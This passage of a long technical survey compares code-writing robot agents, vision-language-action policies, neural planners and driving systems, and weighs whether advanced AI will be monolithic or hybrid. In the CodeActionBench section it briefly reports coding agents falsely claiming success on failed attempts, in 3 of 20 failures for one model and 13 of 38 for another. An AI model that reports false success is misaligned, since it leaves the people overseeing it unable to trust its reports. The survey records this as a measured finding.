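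On the three shorter LIBERO-PRO suites, the trained model succeeded 78.5% of the time. Fan and colleagues also collected published results for other agents that write code without calling a VLA. These agents' success rates range from 18.2% for CaP-Agent0 to 91.8% for OpenRUA, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so CaP-Agent0's poor result is no longer representative of code-as-policy. But the agents use different functions as well as different models, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

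In the same comparison, π0.5 scores 12.8%, but that figure includes the faulty scores. The corrected runs average about 31%, still far below the better code agents. However, CaPtain's model had practised on the 40 original LIBERO tasks in widely varied layouts, which is in-distribution training. Chen and colleagues found that varied layouts improve a VLA too, so a fair comparison would train π0.5 with the same variety of layouts.

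Outside LIBERO, CaPtain's results are mixed. Without further training, it succeeded 83.3% of the time on four tabletop tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv, but 22.6% on the two-armed tasks of RoboTwin 2.0 and 0.8% on RoboDojo, which also uses unfamiliar arms. It could not wipe up a spill, because its movement functions do not let the arm keep pressing down. A list of functions limits a programming agent much as a list of operators limits a planner, and better reasoning cannot produce a movement that no function allows.

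### What should the model leave to the code?

A programming agent can extend its own list of functions. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two language-model agents. A programming agent writes and revises tools, such as one that picks up an object and places it somewhere else. An execution agent then looks at the scene, calls one tool, looks at the result and chooses the next call. The tools do not change during the test.

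The team tried this with four frontier models on five simulated RoboDojo tasks, including pouring, stacking blocks and folding clothes. When the models directed the gripper from one position to the next, they succeeded in 18% of 100 episodes. With the tools, they succeeded in 53%. More than half of the difference comes from a block-swapping task, which the models completed in 19 of 20 episodes with the tools and never without them. The tools for that task included a procedure for putting a block on a pad, which is a large part of the solution. On the other four tasks, success rose from 22.5% to 42.5%.

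Another of their comparisons separates the benefit of having the tools from the benefit of seeing each result before choosing the next step. Two of the models inspected the scene and then wrote a complete program that used the same tools. The program could branch according to what each tool returned, but the model took no further part. These programs succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes. When the same models chose each call after seeing the result of the last one, they succeeded in 28. Code was useful for carrying out a movement but worse than the model at deciding what to do next, probably because a program can respond only to the problems its writer foresaw.

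The remaining failures came largely from perception. A person choosing points on the screen with the same tools succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes. For folding clothes, the programming agent revised its pick-and-place tool seven times, guided by one of the researchers, until the tool could pinch cloth and coordinate two arms. A human operator then folded the clothes in 4 of 5 attempts, but the models succeeded in only 3 of 20. They often placed the grasp point at the very tip of a sleeve, where the gripper's fingers closed without catching any cloth.

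Claude Opus 5.5 with tools averaged 60.0% on the five tasks, compared with 58.1% for the best learned policy on RoboDojo's public leaderboard, which follows a different test procedure. Each model was tested on only five episodes per task. With GPT-6 Astra on the physical robot, the system served hot dogs in all ten trials and folded clothes in eight. Ge and colleagues did not count the resources spent on writing the tools or on human guidance. Several of them work for Hexafuture, a robotics company.

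Code agents are also slow. The simulated episodes with tools took between 9 and 20 minutes on average, depending on the model, and CaPtain's took about 7 minutes. TiPToP completed the easiest crackers scene in 15 seconds, although that was a different task. Such long episodes show why code agents are poorly suited to catching a moving object.

The functions can also be VLAs. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe EMERGE-Policy, in which a language model calls VLAs and world models as skills and checks the outcome after each step. They report gains over π0.5 of 2.0% on LIBERO and 2.6% on LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO gain is small partly because π0.5 had little room to improve there.

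### Programming without specialist vision tools

Most of these agents rely on separate networks to find objects, and some also use depth cameras. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes both, so its agents see only ordinary colour images. To locate an object in space, an agent picks the same point in two views, and a function calculates the position from the camera geometry. The agent must then choose a grasp itself.

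The benchmark has 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Nine combinations of a model and a harness (the controlling software) attempted each task three times. Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. GPT-6 Astra did best and solved 22 tasks at least once. Claude Opus 5 scored 49.3% in one harness and 45.3% in another, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 20.0%. Since every combination used the same robot functions, the choice of model makes a large difference to success, even after allowing for the different harnesses.

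Stronger models also failed in different ways. In 280 of the 491 failed attempts, nothing confirmed that the gripper had reached the right place. But for the three best combinations, over half of the failures came later, when the robot failed to grasp an object, lost it or did not put it where it belonged. TiPToP had the same trouble with grasping, even though it plans in a completely different way.

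A code agent also has to recognise when it has finished. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of its 38 with the standard harness. A person can read the program behind a false claim but would still need to check the table.

All of these attempts took place in simulation, and each task had one fixed arrangement of objects. The results therefore show whether a model can solve a given scene, but not whether it could still do so with the objects rearranged.

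### Google's claims for Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to developers on 13 October 2026. Google says the model scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about the physical world (Financial Express, 2026). This is relevant to planning, but a model can answer questions about a scene correctly and still be unable to pick up the objects in it.

A more direct demonstration involved cornhole, a game in which players throw beanbags at a hole in a board. According to Panamericana's *Google lanza Gemini 4 Argon*, Argon analysed a video of a person playing and generated instructions for Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. The robot achieved seven consecutive throws, in simulation and physically. Even if all seven landed, the robot's reliability is hard to estimate without knowing how many sets of seven Google tried, because a robot that lands 65% of its throws would land all seven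 in about one set in twenty.

Fan and colleagues describe Google's code-as-policy workflow for Argon as built around ready-made skills such as grasp and place. The workflow is therefore closer to the easier part of CaP-X than to CaPtain or CodeActionBench.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* relays a report that the language model Argon also created thousands of simulations from real camera data, which Google DeepMind used to train its latest robot system. When a language model helps produce training data this way, progress in writing code can strengthen end-to-end policies as well as hybrids.

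### Can the model skip the program?

A vision-language model can also output movements directly. In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen-3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. The model receives a picture from the robot's wrist camera, with the gripper's three axes drawn on it, and the distance to the nearest surface ahead. It outputs a line of numbers giving the direction and length of the next movement, the rotation and the gripper opening. Fixed software converts these into joint angles, the arm moves, and the model receives a new picture.

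Without any robot training, the model succeeded in 79.4% of trials on six simple physical tasks, such as picking up a block, closing a laptop and folding a towel. π0.5 needed about 30 demonstrations per task to do as well, and reached 96.7% with 50. But when the team changed the objects' positions, orientations and colours, π0.5 with 50 demonstrations fell to 40.2%, while the model without robot training scored 77.3%.

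This is strong evidence that a robot can use a language model's general knowledge without a program, a set of predicates or a library of skills. The model still needed explicit geometry, and success fell to zero when the researchers removed either the drawn axes or the distance. When it didn't reason in words before answering, it succeeded only 11.7% of the time. It generally failed at harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg, until Yi and colleagues fine-tuned it on demonstrations.

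### Does the network or the code do the work?

Code-as-policy is neurosymbolic in the sense used here. Gary Marcus uses the term similarly for AI in general, applying it to networks that use a code interpreter. On this view, companies that give their language models interpreters have adopted the hybrid approach he has long recommended, whether or not they call it that.

The opposing view is that the network solves the task and the code is only its output. On this view, the network identified the goal, suggested the can and wrote the `if` line, and a person who writes a program does not become part machine when a computer runs it. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to this view, since it uses "end-to-end" for a setting in which its first Gemini Robotics-ER model handles perception, planning and code generation. The same robot could therefore count as a success for either side.

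The two readings lead to different predictions. If the interpreter and the functions make a real contribution, removing them from a given model should reduce its success, and this should remain true as models improve. If the network is responsible for nearly all of the success, removing them should matter less as models improve, and eventually make no difference.

A robot can need both reliable functions and a capable model. Models in CaP-X did worse as they lost ready-made functions, and Ge and colleagues' models did much better with tools than without. But success on CodeActionBench varied enormously between models that had the same functions, and programs written in advance did worse than a model that kept making the decisions itself.

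To decide between the predictions, researchers would have to test several generations of models with and without the same functions and see whether the gap narrows. Ge and colleagues' results weakly suggest that it might. Without the functions, Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the four models. It gained 28 percentage points with them, while the other three gained 36 to 40. With only 25 episodes per model in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

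Even a lasting gap would support only part of the traditional case for symbols. Much of the benefit in these experiments came from reliable movement functions and from checking the result. TiPToP's planner searches systematically and can find a plan nobody anticipated, but an agent can score well on these benchmarks without such a search.

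## What do leading laboratories and deployed robots use?

The more successful programming agents called one tool, looked at the result and then chose the next. Google's current robots work in much the same way, but their main tool is a VLA. Other developers are building similar systems. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists about a dozen families of models meant to do a robot's reasoning, but says their value must still be demonstrated in complete systems. These designs fit neither side's prediction very well, because they contain more than one network but no symbolic planner like TiPToP's.

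### Gemini Robotics 2

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models that Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026. Gemini Robotics ER 2, where ER stands for "embodied reasoning", talks to people, plans the steps of a task and tracks progress. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA, the first in this series to control a humanoid's legs as well as its arms. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot without an internet connection.

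A developer connects the models by declaring the VLA as a tool that ER 2 can call (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). The robot's cameras and microphones stream into ER 2, which can plan the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. ER 2 is based on the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). It therefore sends the VLA instructions in words, and it uses the video to check whether each step has worked.

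*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation, gives the example of a user asking the robot to pack a suitcase for London. The reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends the VLA the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA does some planning of its own. It divides the instruction into movements of a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and may write out even smaller steps, such as moving the gripper to the left.

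When ER 2 directs a VLA, the system is modular but not neurosymbolic. But ER 2 can also call ordinary programs. In one demonstration, it had a Boston Dynamics Spot fetch a snack by calling the robot's navigation and arm functions, which is closer to code-as-policy. The same planner can therefore be part of either kind of system, depending on its tools.

### How well it works

Google published success rates for 11 tasks in charts on its launch page. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, transcribes them:

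| Robot | Task | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid, whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Humanoid, five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two arms, simple grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
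| | Put varied tools in a kit | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

A single set of network weights produced all these results. Unscrewing a bulb is far easier than screwing one in, which requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned while turning it. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that the robots are also slow. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that the figures come from Google's own release, with no independent results.

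In another of Google's tests, ER 2 gave instructions to a VLA on a real robot, to a VLA in simulation, and to a person operating a robot by remote control. By Utomo's transcription, it scored 60.0% with the real VLA, 42.9% with the simulated one and 74.0% with the person. If the tasks were comparable, replacing the VLA with a person would remove about a third of the failures on the real robot. The other failures remained with a person in control, so better motor skills alone would not have fixed them. The planner may be responsible for more failures than this suggests, because a person can make sense of a vague instruction.

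ER 2 also misjudges progress. When shown a video of a task, it chose the correct level of completion from five options 57.4% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the best of the other models in Google's chart. It judged from video whether a task had succeeded with 82.4% accuracy, or about one error in every six checks. A robot that moves on after a failed grasp can waste the rest of its plan.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that, after a few hours of data, the smaller VLA succeeded 53.3% of the time on one unfamiliar robot and 75.6% on another, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for its predecessor. It also recommends combining a VLA with a reasoning model that judges whether an action is safe, with low-level controllers that avoid collisions, keep balance and limit force, and with safety mechanisms in the hardware.

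### Figure, NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence

A planner can also send a controller a vector instead of a sentence. In February 2025, the humanoid robot maker Figure introduced Helix, a model made of two networks. The slower one, a vision-language model with 7 billion weights, runs 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a hidden vector to a network of 80 million weights, which sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together, with gradients passing from the fast network through the vector into the slow one. The design is modular, but people can't read what one module sends the other.

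Its successor, Helix 02, came out in January 2026 and adds a third, even faster network that handles balance and whole-body movement. Figure showed it unloading and loading a dishwasher in a four-minute video but, according to Utomo, published no success rates.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1, released in March 2025, has a similar design. A vision-language model runs about 10 times a second, and a second network uses the first model's internal features to generate movements at 120 commands a second. NVIDIA also trained the two parts jointly. Both companies' designs are divided for a practical reason, which is that a model large enough to interpret a kitchen scene runs too slowly to control fingers.

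Physical Intelligence's π0.5 does more within one network than Google's system. It can write out its next step in words, but its action expert also receives the backbone's internal state, so unlike Google's VLA, it does not depend on the words alone. The company's newer π0.7, from April 2026, can also take instructions from a small high-level model.

Google trained its two Gemini Robotics 1.5 models separately. Both started from Gemini, and Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, says that Google then fine-tuned them on different data sets for their roles. Separate training makes either model easy to replace, and ER 2 can work with any VLA. But gradients from errors in the robot's movement cannot update the planner, as they can in Helix.

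### Does a separate planner help when both parts are neural?

Google's first evidence came from eight long tasks, including sorting rubbish by local rules and putting blocks in a drawer in nine steps. Without a separate reasoning model, the Gemini Robotics 1.5 VLA completed at most 44% of a task on average, even when it generated reasoning in words. With a separate reasoning model directing the VLA, average progress was often close to 80%. The comparison overstates the benefit of separation itself, because the reasoning model was larger than the VLA and could search the web, which at least three of the tasks required.

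A comparison between two planners above the same VLA is more informative:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Changing the planner halved the failures, which suggests that planning was the main weakness of the first system. As with TiPToP, the team could trace failures to a particular part of the system.

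Hu, Shridhar and colleagues ran a larger and better-controlled test at Google DeepMind, reported in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026). In their systems, the planner gives the VLA an instruction, lets it run for a few seconds, and then looks again.

The team compared three systems with the same VLA. In the first, the VLA received the user's request directly. The second had a simple planner that did not reason before answering. The third combined the best options from the team's earlier experiments, including a planner that reasoned first and had notes from previous attempts. Each simulated score is an average over five tasks with 200 trials each:

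| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions | Fruits placed correctly, real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best planner | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

A simple planner made no difference on short tasks, where there is little to plan, but helped a good deal on the others. The best simulated system had an unrealistic advantage, since the simulator supplied data on which objects were touching and helped it judge when a step was complete. The real robot's planner did well without this help, although 15 fruits in five trials are a small sample. The team found the same ranking with different models, using Alibaba's Qwen3-VL to direct π0.5 on three tasks adapted from LIBERO. The VLA alone scored 43.3%, the simple planner 70.0% and the best planner 83.8%.

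The VLA's ability to follow unfamiliar wording mattered more than the planner's size, which made little difference. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction, the whole system's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. This may help explain why π0 did so badly when given correct plans for the Towers of Hanoi.

A reasoning model also helps with rearranged scenes. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) used nine different models to direct π0.5 on the three shorter suites of LIBERO-PRO. The average score ranged from 44.3% to 53.3% depending on the model, roughly 14 to 23 percentage points above π0.5's corrected average of about 31%.

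These results concern VLAs that are poor at long tasks. Hu and colleagues write that a planner would be almost pointless above a "perfect" VLA, which could complete any request directly, but they think it more realistic that future VLAs will become very reliable at short commands and not at long ones. If they are right, separate planners will remain useful for some time, though their advantage will shrink if training on longer tasks works better than expected.

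### VLA-OS

All these comparisons add a second large model to a robot that already had one. To test whether the arrangement itself matters, *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built several VLAs with the same pretrained language model, image encoders and demonstrations. It kept the added parts to about 5% of the size of the vision-language model, so that no design would win simply by being bigger.

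The baseline model outputs only actions. The others also learn to produce a plan, in one of three forms: a description in words, a set of boxes and paths marked on the image, or a picture of how the scene should look a few steps later. Gao and colleagues arranged planning and action in three ways:

- In the implicit version, one network learns to plan as an extra training exercise. When the robot is working, it produces no plan and acts directly.
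- In the explicit version, one network produces a plan first, and the part that generates actions reads the internal state from which the plan came.
- In the hierarchical version, one network plans and another acts. They train separately, and only the finished plan passes between them.

The team tested these on LIBERO-Long, where the baseline scored 66.0%.

| | Plan in words | Boxes and paths | Future image | All three |
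| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit | 68.0% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| Explicit | 60.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 50.7% |
| Hierarchical | 63.5% | 69.0% | 71.7% | 74.2% |

The hierarchical version scored highest, but it beat the implicit version, which reached 73.3% with its best combination of plans, by less than one point. That gap is too small to mean much, so most of the benefit came from learning about plans during training, which an end-to-end policy can also do. The robot did not need a separate planner while it was working, and it did not even need to produce a plan.

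The explicit version, which makes a plan and acts on it within the same network, usually performed worse. Gao and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate over a plan of about 2,000 tokens and then affect the part that generates actions. In the hierarchical version, the second network also receives the original images and can partly correct a bad plan. The action part of the explicit version had no direct access to the images, so the hierarchical version's advantage may come from that access rather than from using separate networks.

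Results on other tasks were similar. For folding and straightening real cloth and rope, the baseline scored 28.5%, the best single-network version 35.4% and the hierarchical version 33.6%. On simulated two-arm tasks, the scores were 21%, 28% and 29%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hierarchical version generalises best, but they base this on scenes with changed colours, lighting, objects and camera positions, where all three designs mostly failed, with scores of 7.4%, 6.2% and 6.1%.

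Using language to link the parts also has drawbacks. Plans in words did worse than plans in images and took about 1.9 seconds to produce, compared with 0.09 seconds for a future image. Google's system uses words anyway, probably because large models can already plan in them and people can read them.

VLA-OS was a small-scale study, with fewer than 10,000 demonstrations and mostly small models that had no previous robot training. It left out systems whose planner calls fixed skills, so it did not test symbolic planning. It also cannot show what happens when the planner is a frontier model with knowledge that the VLA lacks, as in Hu and colleagues' tests. Together, the two studies suggest that a separate neural planner helps mainly by adding knowledge and reasoning, and that dividing a network in two without adding any knowledge gains little.

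### Driving

Google forbids developers to use ER 2 where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury, such as in transportation. But cars are the largest deployment of embodied AI, and two leading companies, Waymo and Tesla, describe quite different designs.

Waymo, which like Google belongs to Alphabet, described its system in December 2025. One part of its foundation model combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar, and reacts quickly. Another part, a vision-language model trained with the help of Gemini, interprets unusual situations. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. The whole model can be trained end to end, but it also produces structured outputs, such as a list of objects and the layout of the road. Separate software checks the proposed path and can reject it before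 the car follows it. Google recommends a similar arrangement for robots.

In early 2024, Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software announced a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in October 2025 that the network goes from camera images to steering and acceleration, with gradients flowing all the way back. He said it can also produce outputs for people to inspect, such as a 3D reconstruction of the surroundings or an explanation in words. Even Tesla's engineers want these readable outputs, although the car can drive without them.

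Waymo's safety record is better documented than Tesla's. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. That percentage is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, but Waymo's driverless mileage had passed 100 million before the end of 2025. Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes for cars using its software. Those figures mostly describe cars with a person at the wheel who is supposed to take over when the software makes a mistake, so they measure the software and the driver together. When Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat.

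Comparing Waymo with Tesla is a poor test of modular against end-to-end design because too much else differs. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, while Tesla's rely on cameras. Waymo prepares detailed maps and carries passengers only in areas it has chosen, with remote staff who can give a car guidance on request. Tesla sells its software to owners who use it on all kinds of roads. If a Waymo car stops for a pedestrian in the dark and a Tesla does not, the reason may be the lidar. A test of architecture alone would run both designs with the same sensors, on the same roads and under the same operating rules, and neither company has published one.

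### Which of these systems are monolithic?

The answer depends on whether "monolithic" refers to training, construction or opacity:

| System | Trained as one? | Built as one? | Opaque at run time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Robotics 2 with ER 2 | No | No | The instructions are readable, but the VLA's control of movement is not |
| Figure's Helix | Yes | No, two networks | Yes, the link is a hidden vector |
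| NVIDIA's GR00T N1 | Yes | No, two connected parts | Yes |
| π0.5 | Mostly | Yes | Partly, since it writes a short instruction first |
| Waymo | Mostly, apart from the checks | No | Partly, since it lists objects and the road layout |
| Tesla | Yes | Yes, by its own description | Mostly, though it can produce readable outputs |

Only Tesla's system comes close to being monolithic in all three senses. Helix and GR00T N1 are jointly trained and have opaque internals, but each has more than one part. Google's robots are the least monolithic of the six, but nearly all of their competence comes from two large networks. None of the companies describes a planner that searches over predicates and operators. Any explicit structure in these systems is mostly in the instructions that pass between networks and in the checks that prevent dangerous movements.

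## How likely is it that advanced AI will be monolithic, and what depends on it?

Companies chose those six designs to suit the networks, chips and data of 2024 to 2026, and they may choose differently once their systems are more capable. People also often confuse the claim that advanced AI must be monolithic with the claim that it will be, and any forecast has to separate the two.

### Must and will

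The "must" claim is that no system with separately built, readable parts could reach general intelligence. Sutton's bitter lesson doesn't establish this, because it describes a pattern in past research, not a limit on what is possible. There is also reason to doubt the claim, because a hybrid can contain any network as one of its parts. If a future VLA could do every household job, so could a hybrid whose planner handed each whole job to that VLA, though it would need some extra software.

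The opposite claim, that general intelligence must contain symbols, is no easier to prove, because a large enough network could in principle learn to imitate a planner. Sublime (2024) argued in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. One of his examples was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. At first it could play only one of the game's three races, and it could not adapt to maps outside its training, much as π0.5 had trouble with rearranged LIBERO scenes. But such failures reflect gaps in a network's training, and Chen and colleagues removed part of π0.5's weakness just by varying the demonstrations.

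Whether advanced AI will be monolithic depends on costs, data and what customers want. We can assign this a probability, and new evidence should change it by a definite amount.

### How far should the results of 2026 move a forecast?

Suppose someone starts out 70% confident that advanced AI will be monolithic. Call that outcome *M*, and let *E* be the finding that hybrids compete with end-to-end policies on some robot tasks in 2026. The person also has to judge how likely *E* was in each case. Say it had a 60% chance if monolithic systems are going to win in the end, and an 85% chance if they are not. Bayes' rule then gives

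P(*M* | *E*) = P(*E* | *M*) P(*M*) / [P(*E* | *M*) P(*M*) + P(*E* | not *M*) P(not *M*)]

= (0.60 × 0.70) / (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.30) = 0.42 / 0.675 ≈ 0.62

The forecast falls from 70% to about 62%. All three inputs are illustrative. The starting probability has the largest effect on the result, since someone who began at 60% would end at about 51%. Of the two likelihoods, the first matters more. It is the chance of seeing competitive hybrids now if monolithic systems win later, and the table shows how the forecast changes with it:

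| Chance of *E* if monolithic systems win | Chance of *E* if they do not | Forecast after seeing *E* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 85% | 69% |
| 60% | 85% | 62% |
| 36% | 85% | 50% |
| 20% | 85% | 35% |

To drop from 70% to even odds, a person would have to think that competitive hybrids would be quite surprising if single networks eventually win. It's hard to see why they would be, since hybrids tend to do well while data are scarce, because their designers supply knowledge that a network would otherwise have to learn. Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American that her hybrid for answering questions about objects reached 92% accuracy with 1% of the examples that a pure network needs for 99%. Sridharan reports that his group's system for software agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners matched or beat existing methods with about 5,000 examples instead of a million. The system combined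 logical reasoning with simple learned models of the partners' behavior.

Robot data are currently scarce, so both sides should have more or less expected hybrids to lead in 2026. The figure is 85% rather than 100% because hybrids could have been weak in 2026 and still won later, for example once learned skills became reliable enough for a planner to depend on.

TiPToP's results on the tabletop and in MolmoSpaces, and the planners' results on RoboLab, probably share a cause, which is how little robot data the VLAs had. The later results therefore add much less evidence than the first, and it would be a mistake to repeat the full update for every benchmark. Five findings of this strength would lower the forecast from 70% to 29% only if they were independent.

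The definition of *M* can matter more than any of this evidence. Two people who agree about every experiment could still be 40 points apart if they define *M* differently. If one call to a calculator or a collision checker makes a system non-monolithic, 70% is probably too high a starting estimate, since language models already call such programs routinely. If a system counts as monolithic whenever most of its ability comes from one network, 70% may be too low.

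### Speech recognition and translation

The likelihoods need not be pure guesses, because other fields have already been through this dispute. For decades, a speech recogniser looked for the sequence of words *W* that best explained a recording *X*:

*W*\* = argmax over *W* of P(*X* | *W*) P(*W*)

An acoustic model and a pronunciation dictionary supplied the first factor, the chance that those words would produce that sound, and a language model supplied the second, the chance that anyone would say those words. In the 2010s, engineers put a deep neural network inside the acoustic model, kept the other parts, and called the result a hybrid.

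At first the hybrids were well ahead. In 2015, researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon tested an early end-to-end network on voice searches. It got 14.1% of words wrong, or 10.3% with a separate language model, while Google's best hybrid got 8.0% wrong. At the end of 2017, a Google team reported an error rate of 5.6% for an improved end-to-end network and 6.7% for the company's best conventional system. The later network had trained on about 12,500 hours of speech, roughly six times as much as the first. The 2015 comparison was therefore weak evidence that hybrids would stay ahead.

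Commercial use changed more slowly. Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that single networks led most benchmarks but that a large proportion of commercial systems were still hybrids, because companies cared about more than accuracy and engineers had spent decades adapting hybrids to production. Vielzeuf and Antipov (2021), in *Are E2E ASR models ready for an industrial usage?*, tested the two objections to end-to-end models that earlier work had raised most often, poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of speech and high running costs. At the telecoms company Orange, they found that end-to-end models beat a hybrid baseline on both accuracy and efficiency. By 2023, Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, described single networks as the prominent approach. It is less clear how many commercial services still use hybrids.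 *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports that most do, but it cites an earlier survey by Li rather than a new count.

Machine translation also moved from symbolic to neural systems. Drexler (2019) recalls in *Reframing Superintelligence* that programs built on symbolic descriptions of grammar and meaning fell short of their promise, even after researchers added statistics from large collections of text. Neural systems then took the lead, although at the time they often struggled with sentence structure and logical implication.

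Even so, the neural translators of that period kept a small symbolic part. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, but always choosing the most likely word can produce a poor sentence. A short program called beam search therefore keeps several partial translations, extends each by a word, and discards all but the most probable. Machine translation dropped its linguistic rules but still benefited from this general search method, which has no rules specific to French or German.

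### Games and mathematics

Search lasted longer still in board games. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions, too many to examine. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a network to pick moves worth exploring and a tree search to explore them. According to Sublime, the network first learned from 30 million moves in 160,000 human games, then improved by playing against itself.

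AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which also played chess and the Japanese game shogi, dispensed with the human games. For each position, the network produced a probability *p*(*a*) for every move *a* and an estimate *v* of who would win. The search used these to look ahead and arrived at a better set of probabilities, π(*a*). When the game ended with result *z*, training reduced

ℒ = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ_a π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

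together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term corrects the estimate of the winner. The second trains the network to choose straight away the moves that the search had taken longer to find. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better moves to learn from.

This training moved much of the search's skill into the network, but not all of it. In DeepMind's 2017 tests, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a European champion in 2015. The chess program Stockfish, by contrast, began with search and hand-written rules for judging a position. Its developers added a neural network in 2020 and removed the last of the hand-written rules in 2024, but they kept the search.

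In olympiad mathematics, language models overtook systems built around formal proof within a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. They worked in ordinary prose and finished within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours.

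Formal systems are no longer necessary for finding answers at this level of mathematics, although the 2024 result alone might have suggested that they were needed. Lean is still valuable for checking proofs, because a program can verify a Lean proof, whereas a prose proof needs a competent reader. The company Harmonic reported its own gold-level result in 2025 with proofs checked in Lean.

Four fields are a small sample, and people on both sides of the dispute cite them, but they suggest that the 60% in the calculation is, if anything, too low. In speech and mathematics, single networks overtook hybrids that had recently been ahead. The four fields also suggest which explicit parts might last. Learning replaced dictionaries, grammars and rules of good play, but search and checking survived where the rules are exact and a computer can apply them with little computation, as in chess, Go and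 formal proof. Folding a shirt has no such rules. The nearest thing a robot has to one is that two solid objects cannot occupy the same place, so collision checking may outlast hand-written operators.

### Why a good planner can help its competitor

AlphaGo Zero's training has a counterpart in robotics. A planner can work in simulation, where it has the exact position of every object, and software can record camera images of its successful attempts. A network then learns to produce the same movements from the images. The trained network runs without the planner and can react while the arm is moving.

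If 1,000 simulated robots each attempted a task every 30 seconds and succeeded 46% of the time, which is TiPToP's rate on MolmoSpaces, they would record about 1.3 million successful demonstrations a day. A person operating a real robot by remote control might record a few hundred.

This makes competitive hybrids even weaker evidence against a monolithic future, because a better planner also produces better training data for single networks. But the planner can only demonstrate tasks for which it has operators and skills, and its demonstrations inherit any errors in how the simulator models friction. If AlphaGo Zero is a guide, it may also be worth running a planner on top of the trained network, at least where the planner's model is accurate.

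The other main advantage of a single network is that its parts can be trained together, although Figure and NVIDIA also do this with systems made of more than one network. In a pipeline, engineers improve each part by its own measure, which may have little to do with the final result. For example, a network that estimates the shapes of objects may reduce its average error by modelling the back of a banana more accurately, when the robot's success depends on a few millimetres where the fingers close. Training from the final error improves accuracy where it affects the grasp.

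Advanced AI may be less monolithic because some external tools are exact and need little compute. A language model can multiply two long numbers by writing a line of Python, so enlarging the network to do without Python would be wasteful. Drexler expected networks to use conventional programs for physics, graphics and algebra much as people do. Cost could also favour specialised networks over one large one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often choose something cheaper that is good enough. They add that a specialised model might keep a slight price advantage even if frontier models became much cheaper.

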